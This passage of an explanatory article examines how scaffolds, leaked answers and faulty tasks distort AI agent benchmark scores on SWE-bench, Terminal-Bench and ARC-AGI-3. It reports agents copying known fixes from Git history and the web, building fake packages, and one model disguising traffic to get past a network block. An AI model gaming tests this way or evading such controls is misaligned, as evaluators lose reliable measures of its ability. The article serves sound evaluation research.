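None of these changes contains a solution, and most look like general help, but some fit the test closely. For example, the agent reasons at length for its first ten messages, and the developers chose the number ten by looking at how Terminal-Bench tasks unfold. ForgeCode argues that its improvements generalise because they work with several models, but those models all faced the same 89 tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the improvements would help as much on new ones. The article does not mention the solutions in AGENTS.md, and the maintainers do not say which scores those attempts affected.

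Even a builder who sees nothing but the final score can fool themselves by choosing the best of many versions. Suppose that 20 equally good scaffolds each solve every task half of the time. Their scores on 89 tasks will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{89}} \approx 0.053$$

The best of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 60% even though its true rate is 50%. This advantage disappears when the builder reruns the same scaffold, but a hint about a failed test helps on every rerun.

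When an AI model tunes the scaffold, it can repeat this cycle many times without a person reading the changes. It might add the hint about December loans and keep it only because the score rose, and the person who started the process may never learn that the scaffold now describes a hidden test.

### When the scaffold answers for the model

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones. The weaker models answered questions rather than acting as agents, which made the scaffolds' contribution easier to see. The test had 3,900 questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. Each builder received the rules, code for calling the weaker model and 195 sample questions with their answers. It could write any procedure, try it on the samples and revise it. A person then ran the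 finished scaffold on the full test.

These are the results for OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini:

| What GPT-5.4-mini had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt | 0.488 |
| Scaffolds that it had built for itself, averaged on each of two coding platforms | 0.656 and 0.706 |
| All 57 AI-built scaffolds, on average | 0.763 |
| The best AI-built scaffold, by GPT-5.5 | 0.912 |
| A scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

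The 195 samples are exactly 5% of 3,900, so the final test may have included them. That could not explain much of the gain. If the best scaffold had simply stored all of the sample answers, its accuracy on the other questions would still have been

$$\frac{0.912 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.907$$

The builders had put much of the knowledge into ordinary code. Qian and colleagues examined 18 runs in which the scaffold logged how it produced each answer, and found that accuracy rose with the share of questions that code answered alone (a correlation of 0.72). In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions. In another, rules written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically every question, with an accuracy of 0.879. Listing that result under GPT-5.4-mini on a leaderboard would credit a model that contributed almost nothing to it.

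The clearest case is BigToM, a set of two-choice questions built from story templates. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on it with a plain prompt, about the same as guessing, and 1.000 with scaffolds that GPT-5.5 had built. The text often reveals whether a character saw a change happen, and a few rules can derive the answer from that. Qian and colleagues call this a shortcut, but attribute the gains on the other three benchmarks to a genuine reduction in the model's burden. That may be a fair description of how the system improved, but it is less helpful for judging what GPT-5.4-mini can do, because code also answered about half of the questions on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

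Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash started from a higher score and gained much less. Its average rose from 0.761 to 0.871 across five builders, and BigToM accounted for 96% of the improvement. On Hi-ToM and another benchmark, MuMA-ToM, it did slightly worse with the scaffolds than without them. The builders had little to add where the model was already competent, and some of their rules lowered its performance.

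This experiment also shows a weakness in the usual practice of holding back part of a benchmark to detect overfitting. Rules that builders derived from 195 sample questions worked on thousands of others, and scores were on average only 0.021 higher on the samples than on the full test, so by that measure there was hardly any overfitting. But the held-back BigToM questions came from the same templates as the samples, so a rule that depends on the templates would pass the check. Testing whether the rules capture anything about beliefs in general would require new stories that express the same situations in other ways.

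### Separate tasks for training, checking and scoring

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* keeps the builder away from the final tasks more strictly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a scaffold that could call a model and a set of tools but contained no strategy for using them. They tested their method on WebArena-Verified and on BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. For each benchmark, they used 200 tasks for training, 50 as a gate and 50 for the final score.

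On the training tasks, an AI optimiser examines a group of failures, including the functions that ran and the evaluator's feedback, and rewrites the code involved. It may not write task identifiers, expected answers or fixed solutions into the scaffold. After a set number of repairs, the system runs the scaffold on the gate tasks. It keeps the new version $h'$ only if its success rate on the gate set $G$ is at least as high as that of the last accepted version $h$:

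$$SR_G(h') \geq SR_G(h)$$

Otherwise, it discards all changes since the last accepted version. The optimiser never sees results from the final tasks, so they remain a fair test even after the gate tasks have influenced dozens of decisions. Storing answers to the training tasks does not help on the final tasks either, because the tasks are different.

Li, Li and colleagues compared the result with a standard agent that chooses tool calls one at a time. The models range from 4 billion to about 120 billion parameters, and the table gives the percentage of final tasks solved.

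| Model | WebArena-Verified, standard agent | WebArena-Verified, grown scaffold | BrowseComp-Plus, standard agent | BrowseComp-Plus, grown scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.0 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.7 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7 | 45.3 | 12.0 | 29.3 |

With the grown scaffold, a model with 4 billion parameters did as well on WebArena-Verified as one with 120 billion. The scaffold called the model only about two to five times per task, compared with 22 to 38 times for the standard agent, and it contained special code for shopping, forum and map tasks. This code evidently held most of the knowledge that decided success. Someone comparing the three models with this scaffold would conclude that they were equally good at using websites, although the standard agent shows a large difference between them. On BrowseComp-Plus the larger models kept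 a clear lead, so the code could not replace everything the model contributed there. All of these figures are uncertain by up to 13 points either way because each final set had only 50 tasks.

The gate seems to matter. In a shorter experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, the full method reached 36%, compared with 22% without the gate. In the version without it, success on the gate tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% as later repairs damaged earlier ones. Each version was trained only once, and the difference amounts to seven tasks.

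Separating training tasks from final tasks does not remove every kind of test knowledge. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a training task and a final task may differ only in a product name unless all tasks from the same template are kept in the same set. As with SteP's policies, the results also do not show how well the special code would work on unfamiliar sites.

### Defective tasks and scores that were too low

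While leaks inflated some entries' scores, faults in Terminal-Bench itself made many agents look worse than they were. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re checked version 2.0 with automated tests and a language model and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The corrected version, 2.1, came out in May 2026.

Terminal-Bench (2026) describes three kinds of fault. Nine tasks depended on outside material, such as software on the internet, that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight did not allow enough time or computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL.

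Faults of this last kind increase the advantage an agent gets from a leak. An agent that followed the instructions for the database task would produce PostgreSQL and fail, however well it understood databases, while an agent with access to the test folder could see what output would pass. The gap between their scores would include both the benefit of the leak and the penalty for following instructions, much as the unstated requirements in SkillsBench exaggerated the value of its skills.

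Across 19 agents, the corrections raised scores by up to 12 points. The largest gain went to Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code. The ranking barely changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. This measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of agents. With 19 agents, a value of 0.958 could result from 12 of them moving two places each. That is a small change for the table as a whole, but it could still decide who comes first. The order stayed stable because every agent had faced the same defective tasks. A leak in one developer's scaffold has the opposite effect, since it may barely alter the average while putting the wrong agent on top.

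Time limits can also make a difference between scaffolds look like a difference in ability. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from the company's Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time per task.

The maintainers later moved the grader into a separate container in Terminal-Bench 3.0, so an agent can't find or alter it in its own environment. Reviewers also test new tasks with agents that deliberately look for ways to cheat. A scaffold could still include recorded solutions to public tasks, although these won't help with new tasks until someone records solutions to those too. For version 4.0, the maintainers fixed another 19 tasks and defined what the version numbers mean. Developers must rerun their agents when the first number changes, but the maintainers only need to regrade existing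 work when the second changes.

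## Answers left in repositories and on the web

An agent can also find a solution that nobody put in its scaffold. Many benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, or of puzzles from past contests. These tasks are realistic and easy to grade because their solutions are known, but those solutions are usually on the internet, and sometimes on the same disk as the task. Whether the agent can reach them depends on the evaluator's set-up.

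In the library example, suppose the evaluator uses the loan program as it stood in March, and a colleague fixed the due-date line in April. Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that stores every saved change, called a commit, in a hidden folder named `.git`. If the evaluator copies that folder and rewinds only the visible files to March, the folder still contains the April fix. The command `git log --all` lists it, and one more command displays the corrected line.

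### Later commits in SWE-bench

Until 2025, SWE-bench let agents see commits made after the bug report, some of which contained the fix. Users discovered the fault that year when they found agents reading these commits while working on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers already had code to hide later commits, but it missed some. After a quick first search, they thought that only a tiny fraction of runs had exploited the fault, and only runs with recent models.

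The maintainers then removed the later history from the benchmark's images, the ready-made disk copies in which the tasks run. They did more cleaning in early 2026, as Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor was still using images from before the repair. Evaluators who downloaded the old images will still have the leak until they replace them.

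SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark. Datacurve found that most models ignored the repository history, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed by reading the answer there in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed.

### CAISI's search of its own logs

CAISI looked for solution contamination in logs it had collected for other purposes. On Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, it found three successes in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the web, and one in which OpenAI's older model o3 had done so. Competitors often publish write-ups after a contest, and some of these include the flag. GPT-5 downloaded such pages and searched them for the flag's first letters. The configuration file that gave agents a solution without a web search also belonged to a Cybench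 task.

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave agents internet access so that they could install the software packages each task needs. o3 used this access to download the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, from GitHub or through the package installer, and read how someone else had fixed the bug. CAISI found that o3 succeeded this way on two of 498 tasks, and that the other four models never did. Claude Opus 4 read some later commits, but never the official solution to its task.

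People checked every success that CAISI reported, but its search tool may have missed others, so these counts are minimums. The number of attempts also differed between models. Because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the counts are a poor guide to how often newer agents look up answers.

The review also showed that published scores may not be comparable. Other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, and CAISI learned this only by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have access. Two institutes could therefore publish scores for the same benchmark after giving their agents different opportunities to find the answers.

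### Cursor's sealed rerun

Cursor sells a coding tool and makes its own model, Composer. It built an AI auditor that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest reasoning setting) on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the finished fix or the corrected file online and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that showed the hidden tests and the official solution.

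Even a small clue could lead an agent to search for the answer. One task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The task's image contained a newer copy of jq without the bug. When the agent couldn't reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix.

Jain then reran both benchmarks in a sealed set-up that replaced the Git history with a single commit and blocked the internet except for a list of sites that supply software packages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

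| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, sealed | Multilingual, open | Multilingual, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | – | less than 1 point lower | 76.3 | 76.1 |

OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.5 at its highest listed setting fell from 77.8% to 74.4%. Because the losses were uneven, sealing also changed the ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting that Jain lists for that benchmark, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last, and Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth.

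Cursor had little reason to invent a result so bad for its own model. But it has an interest in the remedy it recommends, tests based on non-public code, because it has such a test, CursorBench. Jain does not report how often human reviewers agreed with the AI auditor, so the 63% figure is less certain than the change in scores.

### Why a 63% retrieval rate can go with a 14-point fall

Almost two-thirds of Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from looking up the answer, but sealing the test lowered its score by a smaller proportion. The agent may have looked up some fixes that it could have written itself, as programmers sometimes do to save time.

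In round numbers, the model solved 637 of the 731 tasks in the open test, and it had retrieved the fix in 401 of them. It solved 534 tasks in the sealed test. Suppose that the 236 successes without retrieval would all have happened again, and that no earlier failure became a success. The model must then have solved 298 of the 401 looked-up tasks without help. With $S$ for the two scores and $r$ for the share of successes that involved retrieval, the share it could solve anyway is

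$$q = 1-\frac{S_{\text{open}}-S_{\text{sealed}}}{r\,S_{\text{open}}} = 1-\frac{87.1-73.0}{0.63 \times 87.1} \approx 0.74$$

These assumptions are too simple, because agents do not solve exactly the same tasks every time, but a more direct count from another team is close to the estimate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repairs SWE-bench Pro, reports that a leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%).

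Giving zero to every attempt that retrieved the fix, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers do, may be a sensible penalty on a leaderboard, but it is a bad way to estimate ability. If Cursor had done this, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored about 32%, less than half of its score in the sealed test. An agent that looked up an answer might still have been able to solve the task itself, and only a rerun without access to the fix can show whether it could.

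### What else sealing changes

A sealed test also removes legitimate help. Developers often read old commits to learn why code looks as it does, and Cursor's set-up deleted these along with the later ones. It also cut off online manuals. In CAISI's hacking tests, agents used the internet to consult documentation and a public database of factored numbers, a normal resource for code-breaking. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the loss of ordinary tools.

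The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that this was a small part of the fall. If the seal had damaged the working environment in general, that model's scores should have dropped too, but they fell by less than a point on each benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because a newer model may make better use of manuals.

Opus 4.6 is puzzling because Datacurve had caught it reading answers in more than 12% of the attempts reviewed. It may have mainly looked up fixes that it could have written anyway, or it may have behaved differently in the two set-ups. Jain found that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. That instruction contains no information about any task, but it can raise a score by leading the agent to look for the solution.

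Chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites a parallel repair of the benchmark in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Ordinary variation between runs would have produced a more even split. Chance could more easily explain some of the smaller gaps in Cursor's study, such as the 1.1 points GPT-5.5 lost at medium effort.

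The sealed score could still be too high, because Cursor allowed access to package sites. In CAISI's tests, o3 had used a package installer to obtain the repaired code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes blocking GitHub's addresses and moving the original history to a hidden folder, from which the grader restores it at the end. An agent with full use of the command line might find that folder, and copies of the code may exist on other sites. CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete.

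### Sealed tests in autumn 2026

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models with internet access fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). In 152 of these, the agent cited the number of the bug report or of the developers' own fix. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from those runs. They had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, and then blocked the connection itself.

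Attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. The two groups worked on different mixes of tasks, so the 25-point difference does not measure how much the fix helped. For example, agents may search less often when a bug is easy, in which case the difference would understate the fix's effect.

Going offline also caused problems. OpenCode, one of the three scaffolds, downloads its search program the first time an agent needs it, so its search tools failed until Liu and Han installed the program in advance. They also had to drop eight tasks because the grader needed a public web service. Without these precautions, they could have mistaken a broken tool for a weakness of the model or scaffold.

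*GameLogicBench* (2026), a game-programming benchmark, compared runs with the network open and sealed from the start. Its developers tested five combinations of model and scaffold under both conditions, on tasks taken from existing projects. Four of the five retrieved the original source code in the open runs, and all four scored higher in those runs than in the sealed ones.

Non-public code offers less protection than Cursor's advice implies. Superconductor, a company that builds custom benchmarks from its customers' own repositories, audited 339 attempts by agents to reproduce ten changes to its own software. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, reports that agents retrieved the real solution in 49 of them. They reused it directly in 32 cases and studied it to write their own version in the other 17. Most found it in the Git history, but 12 also searched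 GitHub with everyday developer tools.

Superconductor's fix was less drastic than Cursor's. It deleted everything after the starting commit but kept the earlier history, so agents could still consult it. In the rerun, xAI's Grok 4.5, at its highest setting in Cursor's scaffold, fell from first place to eighth. With only ten tasks, some of that drop could be chance, but 20 of the 30 Grok 4.5 attempts had shown signs of retrieval.

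No company's models were consistently the worst in these studies. In CAISI's logs, only OpenAI's models succeeded by looking up answers, whereas Cursor found the largest losses in a Claude model and in its own Composer. Liu and Han found Claude models fetching the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. The studies differed in model version, prompt, benchmark and the state of the images, so a retrieval rate from one set-up is weak evidence about another.

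### The cleaning of SWE-bench Pro

By mid-2026, SWE-bench Pro had problems besides leaks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, for instance because hidden tests require details that the task text omits.

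The revised version came from Scale AI, which had released the original, and Reflection AI. Their team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. It closed several routes to the answer:

| Where an agent could find the answer | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Task text | Rewrote 18 texts that gave away part of the solution or tests, and removed 4 such tasks |
| Files in the images | Repaired 40 images, some of which contained leaked test files |
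| Git history | Removed the commits with the fixes |
| The web | Blocked everything except the connection to the model |

The original text of one task, for the email program Tutanota, specified which function to change and which block of code inside it. The new text describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. Removing a hint can also remove information that a solver needs, so a second engineer, who had seen neither the original text nor the official solution, tried to solve each task from the edited text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Engineers also rejected 45 of the audit's flags outright, including 26 for text that supposedly gave away the solution.

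Blocking the web led some agents to try other shortcuts. When they could not download a software package, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the model Inkling sometimes made a fake one. Their work passed in the container that held the fake, but failed when the team applied only their code changes to a fresh copy. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a package site as traffic to the model, but the network block stopped it.

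Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks left in the cleaned benchmark, with no access to the fixes. Because it is newer than the models Cursor tested, this figure can't show how much the repairs raised scores. But many of the repairs fixed faults that made correct solutions fail, including unstated requirements in 141 tasks, compared with 22 tasks whose text leaked the answer. Unfair tests had lowered scores on the old benchmark, even though retrieval had inflated them.

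### Where a seal cannot reach

Some tests, such as AssistantBench, can't be run offline because they give agents errands that take several steps of online research. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs in which an agent had come across the official answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, or in a research paper. Evaluators can block pages known to contain answers, but they must keep looking for new copies.

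Sealing the test environment also does not prevent training contamination, and the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are older than the models tested on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines this problem in a coding benchmark whose images never contained later history. Nearly all of the benchmark's 4,404 tasks predate the models' training cut-offs. In a separate memory test, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 pieces of the official solutions exactly. When it worked on the corresponding tasks, however, its code contained on average only 20% of the lines in those pieces.

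For all ten models in that study, solutions that closely resembled the official ones passed about as often as the least similar solutions. Copying from memory therefore seems to have added little to these scores. The comparison would not detect a model that remembered where the bug was but wrote its own fix.

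## Whether a score belongs to the model or to the whole system

An agent's score depends on its scaffold even when the test contains no leaked answers, and people disagree about how to handle this. Some think a test should credit only what the model contributes. Others think evaluators should score the model and scaffold together and disclose both, because people use them together. Safety testers have a reason to choose the strongest scaffold they can build, since they do not want to miss a dangerous ability. Some recent results suggest that scaffolds now make so little difference to accuracy that the choice hardly matters.

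### Skill that developers put in

The argument for crediting only the model goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers who supply unlimited knowledge or practice can build a system that excels at its tasks but cannot handle anything new. A measure of intelligence must therefore account for what the system knew at the start and how much it practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

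Suppose one agent works out for itself that the library's loan program needs special care in December, while another follows a procedure for month ends that its developer wrote into the scaffold. Both agents repair the program, but on Chollet's argument, the second repair is better evidence of the developer's ability than of the model's.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which applies this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal by playing. For each level, the score compares the number of actions $a$ that the agent took with the number $h$ that a good human player needed. Up to a cap, it is

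$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. At the release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

At launch, the official leaderboard allowed no scaffold, only the software needed to show the model each picture and carry out its move. The prompt included little beyond the fact that this was a game and the goal was to win. The foundation wanted to exclude agents built for particular games that the developer had already seen. To show how easy these are to build, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. It also wanted to exclude strategies that a developer writes for this type of game in general, objecting that the resulting score measures "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" the system.

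The foundation supports the rule with an experiment. Researchers built scaffolds around three public games, then ran them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both times. The foundation concludes that performance on games the builders knew does not carry over to others. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it names as the builders' targets. By that list, the scaffold helped on at least one new game, so the result is better evidence that scaffolds help on only some new games than that they help on none.

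The foundation still runs a separate community leaderboard for scaffolds, and it expects the most general ideas from them to end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting method that outsiders used with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1.

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, examined when a model can absorb a scaffold in this way. In their theoretical example, the model can only determine whether two points on a map are directly linked. The scaffold queries the model about one link after another and keeps a list of the points it has reached, to find out whether any route connects two distant points. Gai and colleagues prove that a model of fixed depth with only a short chain of reasoning cannot do the whole search by itself on every map, assuming a widely believed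 conjecture in complexity theory. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on records of its own work inside a scaffold. The scaffold had reached 43.6% on competition mathematics with 85 calls to the model, while the trained model levelled off near 36% on its own. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap.

The search procedure complicates the first view. It contains no facts about any particular map, so it is not knowledge of the test, but the model could not have done the work without it.

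### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The no-scaffold rule soon led to a dispute about what counts as part of a model. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official set-up made its model GPT-5.6 Sol look far weaker than it was. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes turning on two settings. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, shortens a long conversation so that work can continue. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

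ARC Prize now reports results under two scaffolds, labels them, and explains that they "answer different evaluation questions". The figures for a newer OpenAI model come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Scaffold | What the model keeps between moves | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its stored reasoning, and a compacted version of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

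TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The article also notes that many reports, including TNW's own, made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter, and Sol's 7.8%, scored with the Standard scaffold.

Nothing in the adapter's description suggests that it contains advice about the games, and its features would help in any long task, so the 37-point gap looks like the result of general help. Chollet's argument gives a clear reason to exclude a hand-written strategy for the games, but it does not settle whether a model's memory of its own reasoning belongs to the model. Customers get that memory by turning on a feature of OpenAI's service. The foundation has moved some way towards the second view by publishing both scores, although it still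 keeps game-specific scaffolds off the official list.

### Scoring the pair

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that an agent's score measures the whole system, including the scaffold around the model. Readers use that score to compare models, track the field's progress and decide what to deploy, but it is suited only to deployment decisions. Comparing models requires either running them all in one disclosed scaffold or testing each in several. The researchers propose attaching a card to each published score that describes the tools, the handling of long histories, the retry rules, the permissions and other parts of the scaffold.

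One objection is that separating the model from the system is artificial, since nobody deploys a model without a scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that models are deployed this way, but reply that a ranking of models is a claim about the models, and readers cannot check it without knowing which scaffold each one used.

Recent results show how much a score can depend on the pairing of model and scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It also tested two companies' own scaffolds with their own models. The table gives the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that two of the models each solved.

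| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2 | 55.6 |

Claude looks better at these tasks in the OpenHands row but worse in the PI row. Neither model did best here with its own developer's scaffold.

The transcripts point to ordinary engineering as a cause. PI sets no time limit on commands, so an agent that starts a command that never finishes can wait until the task's time runs out. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run after the same action has failed several times, and it cut off the model Kimi K3 48 times. Li, Zhou and colleagues added no skills or custom prompts to any scaffold, so knowledge of the test probably explains little of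 these gaps, though a scaffold's developers may have tuned its defaults on earlier versions of the same benchmark.

A scaffold shared by every model can still suit some models better than others. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one scaffold with no benchmark-specific prompts. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% under the original software. Under the shared scaffold, GPT-4o fell to 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 55.7%. After reading the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or put them in the wrong format. Both models are old, but ranking current models in a single scaffold could mislead in the same way.

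### When underestimating is the worse mistake

A safety tester may need to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. If the model fails with a poorly designed scaffold, an attacker with a better scaffold may still succeed. Failure in such a test is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the success rate is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), METR regards its published figures as reasonable lower bounds because more work on drawing out a model's abilities can make a very large difference. It spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Starace also cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved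 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little work on drawing out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot.

The preference for a strong scaffold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of overlooking it and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Safeguards are worth having if

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$$

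If overlooking the ability would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the safeguards are justified once $p$, the probability that the model has the ability, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A tester can then tolerate a scaffold that makes the model look somewhat more capable than it is.

That tolerance does not extend to leaked answers. A scaffold may supply methods that a skilled attacker would know, because the attacker could build the same methods into their own scaffold. But if it supplies the password for the practice target, the agent's success is no evidence that it could break into a target whose password it hasn't been given. The score is then a lower bound only on performance on that test. Safety testers therefore need to look for leaks as carefully as anyone else, even though they have good reason to allow far more help.

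### How much the scaffold changes a score

The fourth view is a factual claim, and the evidence seems contradictory at first. Claude Opus 4.5 has two scores on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% and 55.4%. The gap between them is about twice the 4.9 points that separated the top six models on the same leaderboard when they all used the standard scaffold.

Starace's preregistered experiment found a larger gap on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. It compared three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model, and the third writes a complete plan before it starts. On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles.

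That figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the difference shrinks to 14 points. The true value may lie in between, because the fault occurred when an agent was fetching web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder than the rest. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus by almost the same amount in Starace's analysis, so the tools may account for much of the gap. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 22.6% on the easier level when it planned everything in advance, clearly less than with the three roles and the same tools.

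Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier level, excluding the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder level the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus, the most capable of the three.

Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds made for one benchmark with a general one. The specialised scaffold scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the SWE-bench tasks with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

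The main evidence on the other side comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, whose developers ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 cleaned tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Li, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between passes and failures each factor explains. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Most of the remainder was variation between runs. The scaffold had more effect on the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million per solved task in mini-swe-agent and half as many in Pi. The paper mentions two other studies with similar results. One found small changes in pass rates but up to 40-fold differences in token use, and the other found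 larger differences between models than between scaffolds.

### Why a 28-point gap and a 0.3% share can both be right

A share of variance is not a difference in score. Each attempt either passes or fails, so individual results vary enormously even if nothing about the set-up changes. Suppose that an evaluator runs two scaffolds equally often, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average of $\bar p$. The share of the variance that the choice of scaffold explains is

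$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

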